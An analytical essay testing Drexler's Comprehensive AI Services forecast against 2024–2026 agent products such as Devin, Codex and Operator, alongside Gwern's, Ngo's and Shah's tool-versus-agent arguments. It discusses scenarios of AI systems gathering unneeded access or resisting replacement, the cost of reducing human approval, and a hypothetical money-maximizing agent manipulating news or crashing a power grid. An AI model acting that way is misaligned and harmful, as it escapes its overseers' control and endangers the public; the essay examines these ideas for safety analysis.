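# AI agent products from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the Comprehensive AI Services forecast

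## The services framework and the agent products

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is K. Eric Drexler's model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In this model, AI grows as a pool of services, each performing a task for a client, and general intelligence belongs to the pool as a whole, so no single machine has to possess it. From 2024 onwards, AI companies began selling products they called agents, in which a language model takes a series of actions on a computer towards a user's goal. Drexler had argued that the most ambitious kind of agent would add no compelling value to a world that already had comprehensive AI services, so at first sight these products look like a test of his forecast.

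### The 2019 model

Drexler wrote the text as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Much of that discussion started from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and from earlier work by I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler set out to answer a version of this idea in which the explosion happens inside one system that pursues goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself. He calls such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a term that means much more than "agent" does in product marketing.

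Drexler's alternative begins with the research and development that produces AI systems. He assumes that advances in AI will gradually let people automate all human tasks. These include the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, so AI research will gradually be automated too. The technology will then improve recursively, although no particular system improves itself. Drexler could already point to small cases, such as programs that searched for better neural-network designs within limits that people had set.

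Together, the services in the pool are general because they include developing new services. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, the development services build a system that does it. Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), summarize this by saying that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI. The argument describes a way to reach very capable AI without building an AGI agent. Drexler needs further claims about incentives to show that nobody would want to build one anyway.

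Drexler's standard example of a service is machine translation, where the system takes in a text, produces a translation and is done. He grants that such a system might know an enormous amount, perhaps more than any person, since knowledge of psychology or chemistry can help it get a sentence right. But he holds that this knowledge need not lead it to do anything except translate. If developers optimize the system for both quality and efficiency, the optimization discourages wasting computation on any other goal. He also describes building a translation system as a task with a beginning and an end. On this account, there is little to gain from modelling the translator as an agent with preferences about the future of the world, and most worries about such preferences no longer apply.

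CAIS leaves room for agents. Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he listed stable, task-oriented agents among the things development services would produce. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said, "In this picture agents are not central, they are products."

Drexler wrote the report before large language models had shown what they could do. OpenAI published its first GPT-2 paper a month after the report came out, as he noted in a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*.

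### How an agent product works

A language model on its own only produces text. For the text to have effects, a developer wraps the model in software called a harness, which gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in the company's coding agent, and other agent products work in much the same way.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says that agents "are typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop." The harness puts the user's goal into a prompt and sends it to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats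 until the model returns a final reply. According to the guide, developers commonly add other stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, and may have the agent pause at checkpoints for a person's judgement.

Every result is added to the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing, but models can process only a limited amount of text. Much of the engineering in a harness deals with this limit. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) mentions strategies for managing the context and for reusing text the model has already processed, some of which OpenAI arrived at only after users reported bugs. The Codex harness can also run with models other than OpenAI's, so either the harness or the model can be changed without changing the other.

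Agents that operate a screen run the same loop with different tools. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), each action is a click, a scroll or some typing, and the result returns to the model as a screenshot. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as complete or requests the user's input, as with a login. To click, the model has to work out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training for accurate pixel counting as critical.

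### One bug, three arrangements

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch page for its cloud coding agent, shows a small repair titled "Fix /diff error with special characters" and a passing test for file names in quotation marks. The /diff command shows what has changed in a set of files. A developer might have a similar bug, where the command breaks whenever a file name contains an unusual character.

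With an assistant, meaning a chat or autocomplete product, the developer takes every action herself. She finds the function behind /diff, pastes it into the chat with the error message and gets a corrected version back. She then puts that version into the file and runs the tests. If they fail, she pastes in the new error and tries again.

In a workflow, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance as code. In the simplest form, which Anthropic calls prompt chaining, each call to the model works on the output of the previous call, and ordinary code can check the result in between. Here the first call might name the file most likely to be at fault, and the second might write a patch for it. A script would then run the tests, and a last call would draft a note for the reviewer. If the tests fail, the workflow does whatever its programmer specified, perhaps trying once more and then messaging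 a human. This workflow could fix a hundred bugs of the expected kind cheaply and in the same way each time, but it has no step for a fault in a file that the first call didn't name.

An agent gets the goal and the tools, but nobody sets the order of steps in advance. The model might request a search for the /diff code, read the file it finds, then write and run a test that uses an awkward file name to reproduce the error. Suppose the output shows that the name was already garbled when it reached that code, so the fault is in a helper function in another file. The model then opens that file, edits it, and reruns the test, which passes.

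OpenAI's standing instructions to the product's model require it to run any checks listed in the project's instruction file, commit the change and leave no unfinished edits. At launch, a task took between 1 and 30 minutes. The developer could then read the change alongside the test logs, and OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all the code manually.

The same model could be used in all three arrangements. The next step comes from the developer in the first, the workflow's programmer in the second and the model's own output in the third. Anthropic uses this difference to distinguish workflows from agents. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so the company advises developers to start with the simplest thing that works and to use agents where nobody can predict the number of steps. Coding suits agents because automated tests give them reliable feedback.

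The line between workflows and agents is blurry. Anthropic classes as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into parts as it goes and hands them to other model calls. Its example is a coding product that edits many files. People outside Anthropic used "agent" even more loosely. In a December 2024 note on *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Below, "agent product" means a system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools towards a user's goal.

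### The launches

The scores below are the makers' own figures from launch day, so they don't indicate what later systems can do.

- March 12, 2024: Devin, from the start-up Cognition. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described a system with a command line, a code editor and a browser together in one sandbox. In one demonstration Devin reproduced a bug with logarithms in the mathematics library sympy, then wrote and tested a fix. It resolved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source projects, where the previous best was 1.96%.

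- October 22, 2024: computer use. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) opened a public beta in which the model worked from screenshots and controlled a cursor and keyboard, so that developers no longer had to build a special tool for each program. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. Anthropic put human performance at 70–75% and admitted that during the filming of one demonstration Claude had wandered off to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

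- January 23, 2025: Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gave the agent a remote browser of its own, which the user could take over at any point. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model behind it for graphical interfaces, and reported 38.1% on OSWorld.

- February 24, 2025: Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* moved the loop into the developer's own terminal, where the agent could read and edit the code, run tests and push changes to GitHub. The date comes from Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.

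- March 5, 2025: Manus, from the Chinese company Butterfly Effect. Asia Times has a photograph of its co-founder Xiao Hong explaining the product on that day, and China Daily reported that by Thursday, March 6, people were reselling invitation codes for nearly 100,000 yuan. Manus ran in the cloud and carried on after the user had closed the device, as United Nations University's *Manus Leading the Charge in Autonomous AI* explains.

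- May 16, 2025: Codex. OpenAI had already released an open-source version for the terminal on April 16, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025). The cloud version worked on many tasks in parallel, each in a separate sandbox. OpenAI at first cut off internet access while a task was running, then let users switch it on from June 3.

- July 17, 2025: ChatGPT agent. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT, so that browsing and acting became a mode that a user could select in an ordinary chat.

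- 2026: OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and Claude Cowork, in which Anthropic applied the loop to office work.

### Do the products count against the forecast?

OpenAI and Anthropic described their products in terms that conflict with Drexler's. OpenAI wrote that Operator turns AI "from a passive tool to an active participant in the digital ecosystem". Anthropic presented computer use as a general skill taught to one model in place of task-specific tools, whereas Drexler had pictured a wide range of differentiated services in which agency was optional. Coding agents are also less constrained than his standard example, a translation system, which only returns text. They alter files and run commands, and the model's output determines how many steps they take and when they stop.

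Drexler did allow for task-oriented agents, and a Codex run on the /diff bug has a client, a sandbox and an end. Some of the more alarming product descriptions refer to ordinary tasks. In the demonstration of Devin, the agent sets up fine-tuning for a language model from a link to a research repository. Wu's advertised claim that Devin "can train and fine tune its own AI models" sounds like the self-modifying machine of the older picture of AI, but the work shown is AI development done to order, which CAIS would lead one to expect.

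"Open-ended" also has two meanings. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, meaning problems whose number of steps nobody can predict. The bug fix is open-ended in that sense, though it finishes when the test passes. An AGI agent's goals are open-ended in the sense that no number of steps would complete them.

This defence of CAIS is too easy if it counts every system that does a job for a customer as a service, because then nothing a company could sell would count against the forecast. The forecast's content lies in narrower claims about the value AGI agents would add, whether broad services come first, how systems improve, how far they specialize, and about bounded tasks and human authority. The agent products of 2024 to 2026 count against Drexler's 2019 forecast if they contradict any of these claims.

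## What the 2019 report predicted and what it recommended

Drexler's report isn't organized as a forecast. It has forty numbered sections, and he admits in the preface that he made only a modest effort to make their terminology consistent. He gives no timetable, and he writes that his account of AI research automating itself assumes nothing about how fast the automation goes or which tasks come first. Many of his statements concern "superintelligent-level" services, which would far outperform people across a comprehensive range of tasks and don't exist yet.

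Even people who discussed the model with Drexler found it hard to describe accurately. Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of many of its conclusions, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he had talked with Drexler several times and revised his summary after Drexler commented on early drafts. He thought he had probably still misrepresented him somewhere.

Six of the report's claims are specific enough to compare with later events. But Drexler was also giving advice, and it takes some work to distinguish his predictions about what developers will do from his recommendations to them.

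### Description and advice

In section 4, Drexler uses the services model to describe how people build AI applications now and how they could go on building them at higher levels of capability. He also prescribes this pattern, arguing that developers should follow it deliberately because it is practical, scales up without limit and avoids the classic dangers of AGI agents. He calls it fortunate that his recommendation matches current practice, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the momentum of AI development. On a slide from his January 2019 workshop talk, he describes this mixture as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

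This makes the report awkward to score. A company that builds a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals contradicts the report if the relevant passage was a forecast, but if it was advice, the company merely ignored it, and the advice may have been good. If every company sticks to bounded services, that supports the forecast only if incentives favored those services, as Drexler expected. Incentives may instead have favored AGI agents, and safety researchers may have talked the companies out of building them.

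There is also some tension between the report's prediction and its recommendation. If AGI agents offered as little as the report predicts, few people would need advice against building them. Drexler didn't regard the matter as settled. His topics for further study include "potential incentives to pursue alternative paths" and potential incentives to violate safety guidelines. These are large questions to leave open, since his forecast depends on such incentives being weak.

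Drexler's descriptive argument is that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare do not in themselves create a need for AGI agents. If he is right, even a company that cared nothing about safety would see little reason to build one. It is therefore probably best to look at motives, because evidence about why a company built a product bears on the forecast more directly than the fact that it did.

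### What "no compelling value" denies

Drexler claims in the title of section 12 that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". In the overview, he writes that they offer "no unique and substantial value in providing general AI services".

He argues for it by challenging two reasons why people had thought AGI agents were more or less inevitable. The first was that AI capable of improving AI would almost unavoidably turn into such an agent. He has already answered this with his model of automated research. The second was that AGI agents would be irresistibly useful. He replies that people want AI to do particular things, such as drive a car or prove a theorem, and that no single service of this kind needs every possible skill. Meeting new demands does require a general ability to add skills, but development services can supply it. A customer with access to those services would already have what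 the AGI agent was supposed to provide, along with some things that a single agent makes difficult, such as separate testing of each component and competing systems that check one another's proposals.

This argument is about a specific kind of AGI agent. Section 12 adds to the earlier description that the agent is opaque and contains both the machinery for developing new capabilities and the capabilities themselves. In his 2018 talk, Drexler explained that he avoided the term "AGI" for his pool of services because people use it to mean an AGI agent.

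Other kinds of agent fit within the CAIS model. In section 12, Drexler lists "stable agent services" among the things that comprehensive AI would include. In section 13.5, he writes that artificial, intelligent and general agent services are "surely useful" and fall within the scope of CAIS. He also devotes a section to training agents with curiosity and imagination in human-like environments, and argues that the skills they learn could serve bounded tasks.

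Drexler's claim is narrower than "agents offer no decisive advantage", a summary that would make the agent products look like a plain refutation. Without the word "AGI", the summary also covers the stable, task-oriented agents that he counted as useful products. Replacing "compelling" with "decisive" distorts the claim less, but it also departs from his usage. He uses "decisive advantages" for what centralized development can gain by pooling information from many deployed systems.

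The value claim would be refuted by a buyer who could get a job done by services but pays for a self-modifying, open-ended agent because it does the job better or more cheaply. The claim would gain support if such agents were on sale and buyers with that choice mostly didn't buy them. Neither test can be run cleanly until comprehensive services exist. The closest available test is whether customers will pay extra for the features Drexler thought unnecessary: an agent's ability to set its own next task, keep working with no defined end, or rewrite itself.

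### Services first, or at least possible first

Drexler predicts that broad, high-level AI services will come before AGI agents. His argument starts from the early part of the standard story of a runaway machine, in which a system becomes very good at improving AI before it acquires the wider skills needed to carry out, say, a workable plan to seize control. For a while, its developers have an excellent AI-development system that isn't yet a catastrophic threat, and they know how to train and run it because they have worked with its weaker predecessors. They would naturally use it for their ordinary development tasks, which would lead to a growing range of services. He adds that packaging the technology as an opaque, self-improving system "might or might not be among those tasks".

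The heading of section 29.3 reads "Broad, SI-level services will (or readily could) precede SI-level AI agents", where SI stands for superintelligent. If a superintelligent agent arrived first, the forecast that services "will" precede agents would be false, but the claim that they "readily could" would still hold as long as developers could have built the services first and chose not to. To refute that feasibility claim, a critic would have to show that building the services first was impossible or much harder than Drexler thought, using evidence about an approach that nobody took.

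Drexler uses this hedge repeatedly. He writes that different services "will or readily could" run on distinct systems, and that today's automated research "will (or readily could)" scale up to comprehensive services. The hedge suits a recommendation, which only requires him to show that the approach is feasible. But he drops it in the afterword, where he writes that "we should expect" a varied and steadily broader range of superintelligent-level services to come before advanced agents, whatever one thinks about the agents themselves. He calls this a robust conclusion. It seems fair to judge his forecast by that version.

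The afterword's forecast would be wrong if the first system with superhuman breadth were a single agent pursuing its own goals, built while nobody could get comparable abilities as a service, and right if rivals, customers and security agencies already had such services by then. The release of a coding agent before some specialized service is very little evidence either way, because the coding agent isn't an AGI agent. How AI companies use their best AI-development systems is better evidence. If Drexler is right, they will assign those systems particular research tasks and see no compelling reason to put the whole process inside one self-directed system.

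### Central improvement

In his separation claim, Drexler argues that developers will, in practice, improve a system best by collecting data from many copies of it, producing an upgrade centrally, testing it and then distributing it. He writes that it would be "a mistake to adopt 'self modification' as a default model" of improvement.

In section 16, Drexler backs this with simple arithmetic. If N agents do similar work and pool their experience, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one agent would need, and each agent's share of the training cost is 1/N. When he was writing, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A fleet of that size could collect a million miles of driving experience if each car drove ten miles. If the developer promptly fixes each new error after one agent has run into it, the chance that any particular agent will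 be the one to run into it is at most 1/N.

Drexler concludes that centralized learning "will likely dominate the development of advanced AI-agent applications". This prediction covers ordinary agents, so it can be tested on the agent products of 2024 to 2026, before superintelligence exists. It holds up if companies keep releasing versions that don't change during use and improving later ones with data from many users. It would fail if agents that retrained themselves during use overtook agents that their makers updated centrally.

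A model that helps write the code for its successor is harder to classify. Drexler treats an AI system that builds AI systems as itself a product of research, so this needn't count as self-modification. But he grants that the term might be natural if new code automatically replaced the old version. The classification therefore depends on whether the model's output goes through a separate process of training and testing before the next release.

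The other hard case is an agent that keeps notes about a particular customer. The 1/N argument applies to agents that share similar tasks, but knowledge of how one firm organizes its code may be useless to everyone else. In this case, local learning could work better than pooled learning without contradicting the rest of the argument.

### Distinct systems for distinct services

The report's predictions about specialization are the most open to refutation. Drexler expected that services such as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy would, or readily could, run on "substantially distinct computational systems", each of which calls on narrower ones. He writes more bluntly in section 8.3 that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". In section 9.3 he writes that skills far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system,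 will be "reliably absent". He also thought it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

Drexler argued that abilities a task doesn't need take up computing resources, so developers who optimize for efficiency will remove them, much as a race car has no room for passengers. He also noted that people master unrelated subjects, such as organic chemistry and customer relations, separately and in parallel. He expected something similar in machine learning, with diminishing returns from extending one system across the full range of human knowledge.

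A single model that performs near the top in many unrelated fields would count against this prediction, and general-purpose language models seem to be an example. Drexler later wrote that language-model technologies had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well.

A defender has two replies. The first is that the sentence about translation describes an *efficient* system, and a large general model is a wasteful translator that cheaper specialists will displace. This reply is reasonable, and it can be tested by checking whether specialists beat general models on price and quality.

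The other reply is that a general model may be specialized on the inside. Drexler cites a 2017 machine-translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. During training, these networks came to specialize in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them roles. But if this kind of division were enough to confirm the claim, a single model that could do everything might confirm it too. The phrase "substantially distinct computational systems" sets a stricter standard, under which it matters whether different services run on different models or on the same model with different instructions and tools.

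### Bounded tasks

The bounded-task claim is Drexler's answer to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The claim has two parts, one about value and one about behaviour, which need different evidence.

On value, Drexler says that pursuing such long-term aims in a task of limited scope and duration "would offer no net benefit" and would waste resources, as with his translation system. On behaviour, he says that developers who optimize a system for bounded tasks will get one that doesn't pursue these aims. He writes in section 11.6, "The stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints", and jokes that the parts of a well-optimized system for developing AI would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

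For this to work, the objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the measure of success has to count resource use and unintended effects against the system. An example that Drexler heard from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in about 1990 shows why. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but a system with that goal could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. If the system has only an hour and its score drops as it uses more hardware, most of that machinery is no longer worth building.

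Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or can be made so. His claim would be in doubt if a system trained on bounded tasks, and properly penalized for resource use and side effects, still gathered access it didn't need or worked to prevent its own replacement. It would be in more doubt if further training made this behaviour more common, but stronger optimization making it rarer would be evidence for his claim.

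Drexler's claim doesn't cover systems trained without these penalties, so some unfavourable results don't count against it. This also makes the claim less reassuring, because developers may find the penalties hard to specify or may not bother with them, and then they shouldn't expect the behaviour he describes.

### Human authority

In section 27, Drexler argues that competition gives people "little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". He concedes that the incentive exists for tactical decisions. Computers already respond faster than people when launching defensive missiles, and a trading firm that refused to use them might lose money. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, are less urgent and may have ambiguous criteria. A system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options for a person to choose from.

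Human choice also need not slow the response to events. Planners have developed and revised American nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. Drexler therefore writes that "we can expect senior human decision makers to choose to retain their authority", unless someone removes them by force.

Drexler would be wrong if companies or armies let AI systems choose their goals or allocate large budgets because rivals who had done so were winning. His claim would still hold if leaders took AI advice on these matters but made the decisions themselves.

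Agent products do take over some decisions from their users, and a defender of the forecast could call all of these decisions tactical after the fact. Under Drexler's own criteria, however, an agent's choice of which file to open is tactical because little is at stake and it's usually clear whether the choice was right. Choosing a company's next product line is strategic, even if an agent does it through many small purchases.

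The criteria also don't address how little authority people may end up exercising. Drexler allows for a leader under time pressure who scans a menu of options and makes "a quick, gut choice". By that standard, an executive who approved the first option every time would still be in charge. Data on how often people reject or change the system's proposals would help show whether they have kept their authority in any useful sense.

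### Agents that people build anyway

These claims are compatible with people building AGI agents. In section 12.10, Drexler says that because so many people want to achieve AGI, it will likely "be realized unless actively prevented". He expects scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations to encourage the work, and comprehensive services would make it easier because they could include building such agents. So the existence of an AGI agent wouldn't refute the value claim. A critic would have to show that its builders had a practical reason, such as profit or security, that services couldn't satisfy.

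In the same passage, Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", which makes his forecast harder to judge. A task-oriented agent might be given a longer memory, then longer assignments, then permission to choose some of its own assignments, and people would disagree about when it had stopped being a service. It's therefore more useful to track separate features, such as self-modification and open-ended goals, than to argue about whether a product still counts as a service.

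Section 14.8 is more damaging to the value claim. There Drexler mentions the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as money-maximizers. Elsewhere he describes a scenario he calls unpleasantly realistic, in which someone gives such a system internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could then take a short position, which pays off when prices fall, and increase the position's value by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

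The owner of such an agent wants it to make money by whatever means it can find, and no amount would finish the job. She doesn't have a list of tasks for services to perform. Drexler could reply that she should ask a planning service for business proposals, choose one and have other services carry it out. That would take more of her attention, and she may be paying for the agent precisely to avoid that.

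In section 19.6, Drexler writes that it's hard to identify bounded human goals that something other than bounded services could serve more readily, and he sets aside "explicitly world-optimizing" goals. He doesn't resolve whether the wish for unlimited money is one of these. If it is, the value claim doesn't cover one of the most common motives in business. If it isn't, section 14.8 contains a counterexample to section 12.

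### Which claims can fail

A broader objection would be that no evidence could count against the services model, and the text offers some support for this. In section 13.3, Drexler states that the "C" in CAIS is, by intended definition, "effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI", so anyone who proposes that an AGI agent could provide services beyond CAIS has misunderstood the model or rejected it. In section 4.4 he calls the model "extraordinarily flexible", and he adds that fully developed services would include a seamless interface to all the others, which would reproduce behaviour that people might have attributed to an aligned AGI agent. A single product that handled every request would therefore be consistent with the model, since it could be the interface to a large pool of services.

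The complaint is correct about capability. If services are comprehensive by definition, no new skill could show that an AGI agent does something they can't. The agent products also can't confirm or refute some of the report's other statements, which hold whatever happens. Two of these are definitions. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he uses "service" to mean performing a task for a client. The third is that nothing that happens after a bounded task ends can contribute to it.

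The claims about order, central improvement, distinct systems and human authority, by contrast, could each turn out false, provided that one reads "will" literally and not as "readily could". The behavioural half of the bounded-task claim could also turn out false, since experiments can test whether training removes a tendency.

Part of the value claim is true by definition, but the rest could prove wrong. Drexler allows that someone might reject his model "on grounds of feasibility or coherence", and feasibility is a broad ground. The definition of CAIS guarantees what the services can do together, but not that they do it well or that anyone can afford them. Drexler himself says that buyers care about quality and reliability as well as scope, and about the time, cost and effort of getting what they want.

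Drexler holds that self-transforming AGI agents would be "strictly more difficult to implement" than the services model, which he says sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. He could be wrong about both. Coordinating many narrow systems might prove slow and unreliable, while a single broad system might be fairly easy to train. Developers with no interest in AGI agents would then have ordinary commercial reasons to put more and more abilities into one system. That system might still lack open-ended goals and the ability to modify itself, so it wouldn't yet be the agent Drexler argued against. But he could no longer cite the difficulty of integration as the reason nobody would take the remaining steps.

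## Arguments that tools would turn into agents

Years before companies sold agent products, several writers argued that developers would turn tools into agents. Part of the debate began with a 2011 discussion in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the idea of "tool AI". He defined a tool as a system that works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to a person. An agent works out the same answer and takes that action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it proposes a route that the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that a general AI could also run as a tool, and that this would be much safer.

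The essayist Gwern first published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 and kept revising it, with references from as late as 2022. He predicted that buyers would systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". He argued that people want to reach their destination, and that good directions are only a substitute for getting there. He thought regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change.

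Gwern uses "agent" for almost any system that learns to choose actions, a much broader category than Drexler's AGI agent. Gwern lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically, which overlooks the agents that Drexler counted among his services. A successful coding agent would therefore support Gwern's forecast without contradicting Drexler's.

### What a person in the loop costs

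Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a fraction *h* of the total time, improving the machine can't make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so better software can't make the system more than twice as fast. As the machine improves, the person takes up a growing share of the time. Eventually it may be worth replacing the person with software that is faster but worse in many other respects.

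People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because of their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess is an easy case for removing the human, though, because the rules define success and a bad move can at worst lose the game.

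To illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical numbers, suppose an agent has a task of 60 steps, each taking one minute of machine time. If a person must approve every step before it runs, and each approval takes ten minutes to arrive, the task takes 60 × (1 + 10) = 660 minutes, or 11 hours. With a single approval at the end, it takes 60 + 10 = 70 minutes. A machine ten times faster would reduce the first figure only to 606 minutes, but the second to 16.

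Suppose that a minute of delay costs $1 and that each step has a 1% chance of an error. An error does its damage immediately, so approval at the end comes too late to prevent it. A person who checks a step beforehand always catches the error, and redoing the step takes negligible time. Over 60 unchecked steps, the agent makes 0.6 errors on average.

- If an error costs $100, the expected cost with approval only at the end is $70 + $60 = $130. Approving every step costs $660, so autonomy pays.
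- If an error costs $10,000, the expected cost with approval only at the end is $70 + $6,000 = $6,070. Approving every step still costs $660, so autonomy doesn't pay.

The two arrangements break even when an error costs about $983. But most tasks probably mix harmless steps with dangerous ones, so the buyer doesn't have to treat every step the same way. Suppose an error could do $10,000 of damage in each of three steps, perhaps by deleting customer records, and $100 in each of the other 57.

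| When the person approves | Time | Expected damage | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before every step | 660 minutes | $0 | $660 |
| Only at the end | 70 minutes | $357 | $427 |
| Before the three dangerous steps and at the end | 100 minutes | $57 | $157 |

Pausing for a person's approval is worthwhile if the expected loss from an error, times the chance that the person catches it, exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose a dangerous step carries an expected loss of $100 and waiting costs $10. If the person has approved hundreds of requests and now catches only one error in twenty, the pause prevents only $5 of expected damage and isn't worthwhile. Gwern similarly worried that people would lose the skill to check a machine's choices, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

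### Drexler's reply about speed

The cheapest arrangement in the table is close to what Drexler expected. He wrote that AI systems could use models of human concerns to decide when to ask for advice. A system would ask when it predicted that people would care about an action but could not confidently predict whether they would approve. Copies of the system would share the answers, so people would have to answer fewer questions.

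His more basic reply is that faster execution doesn't require open-ended goals. In every row of the table, the agent finishes its 60 steps and stops. The buyer saves time by letting the agent decide the steps, and she would gain nothing if it also had plans beyond the task. Drexler had already conceded that competition would push people to hand over such tactical decisions.

Drexler made a related point about automated AI research, where he distinguished participation from guidance and monitoring. People who participate do some of the work inside the research loop and may delay it, while people who set objectives, assess results or watch for danger can do so from outside the loop without slowing it. But he made this argument for basic research, whose outputs need not affect the world directly. He expected many applications to need extensive human involvement, and delays matter most in those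 applications.

The example also suggests how the pressure could spread from individual steps to whole tasks. With the faster machine, the agent works for six minutes and then waits ten for its only approval. The buyer has a reason to let it start the next task without asking, and perhaps to let it choose that task. If she can say beforehand what she wants from all the tasks, she could instead approve a strategy, as Drexler expected senior decision makers to do. If she can't, she has to accept the delays or give the agent a broader goal.

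### Better learning through action

Gwern put more weight on a separate argument, that a system which chooses its own data and computations will learn better than one that is given them. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With examples drawn at random, it needs on the order of 100 to locate the point to within 1% of the line's length. If it can choose its examples, it can test the midpoint, discard half the line and repeat, which takes about seven examples. The number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random and log(1/ε) when the system chooses them, where ε is the permitted error. Gwern's example is a toy problem, so the savings on realistic problems could be much smaller.

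His best-known practical case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and reached positions that the human games didn't contain, which took it from professional to superhuman strength.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough time horizon to benefit from exploration. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of making agents, which Gwern admits are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

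In the learning argument, Gwern's "actions" include a network selecting which part of an input to focus on and a training program selecting the next batch of data. Developers could use both methods to build a translation system that only returns text, so much of the evidence for the argument doesn't concern products that act in the world.

Gwern and Drexler both cite Zoph and Le (2016), who used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, to design neural networks. Gwern treats the work as a case of agency producing better intelligence. Drexler uses it to show that the products of reinforcement learning need not be agents, because the system that does the designing is separate from the network it designs. The experiment is compatible with both views. The learning argument is a good reason to use agents in AI development, but it favours an agent as the finished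 product only if the product has to learn by acting. Even AlphaGo's developers could have stopped its training and released a fixed program.

### One system or many services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo expected the first strongly superhuman system to be an open-ended agent, though he thought services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. One reason was that many tasks are hard to divide. He kept revising his impression of Drexler's ideas as he wrote his post, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another wrote the essay. He also thought many services might need the same underlying abilities, so it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system that could learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

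Ngo objected that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Another service could coordinate the weak ones, but he thought it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow complex plans over long periods. It could then be dangerous even if every service it coordinated was bounded.

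Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar forecast with a clearer order of events. In his summary of Drexler's report and the discussion below it, he predicted that structured collections of services would come first because they need less computing power than integrated systems. Integrated systems would gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grew. As evidence, he pointed out that end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task without dividing it into parts, had already outperformed structured approaches in computer vision and language processing.

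Drexler replied by email that people overestimate the efficiency of AGI agents because they imagine the mechanism inside an opaque box, which hides its complexity. This is a good reply to the claim that a single agent must be simpler, but it doesn't address Shah's evidence, since a system can be complicated inside and still outperform one that engineers have divided into understandable parts.

Shah also predicted, in reply to a commenter named John Maxwell, that if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", someone would build an AGI agent because it could bring large economic benefits that services hadn't already captured. But he thought the services model was more likely than any other single scenario, because it extended existing trends and most of the others required something new.

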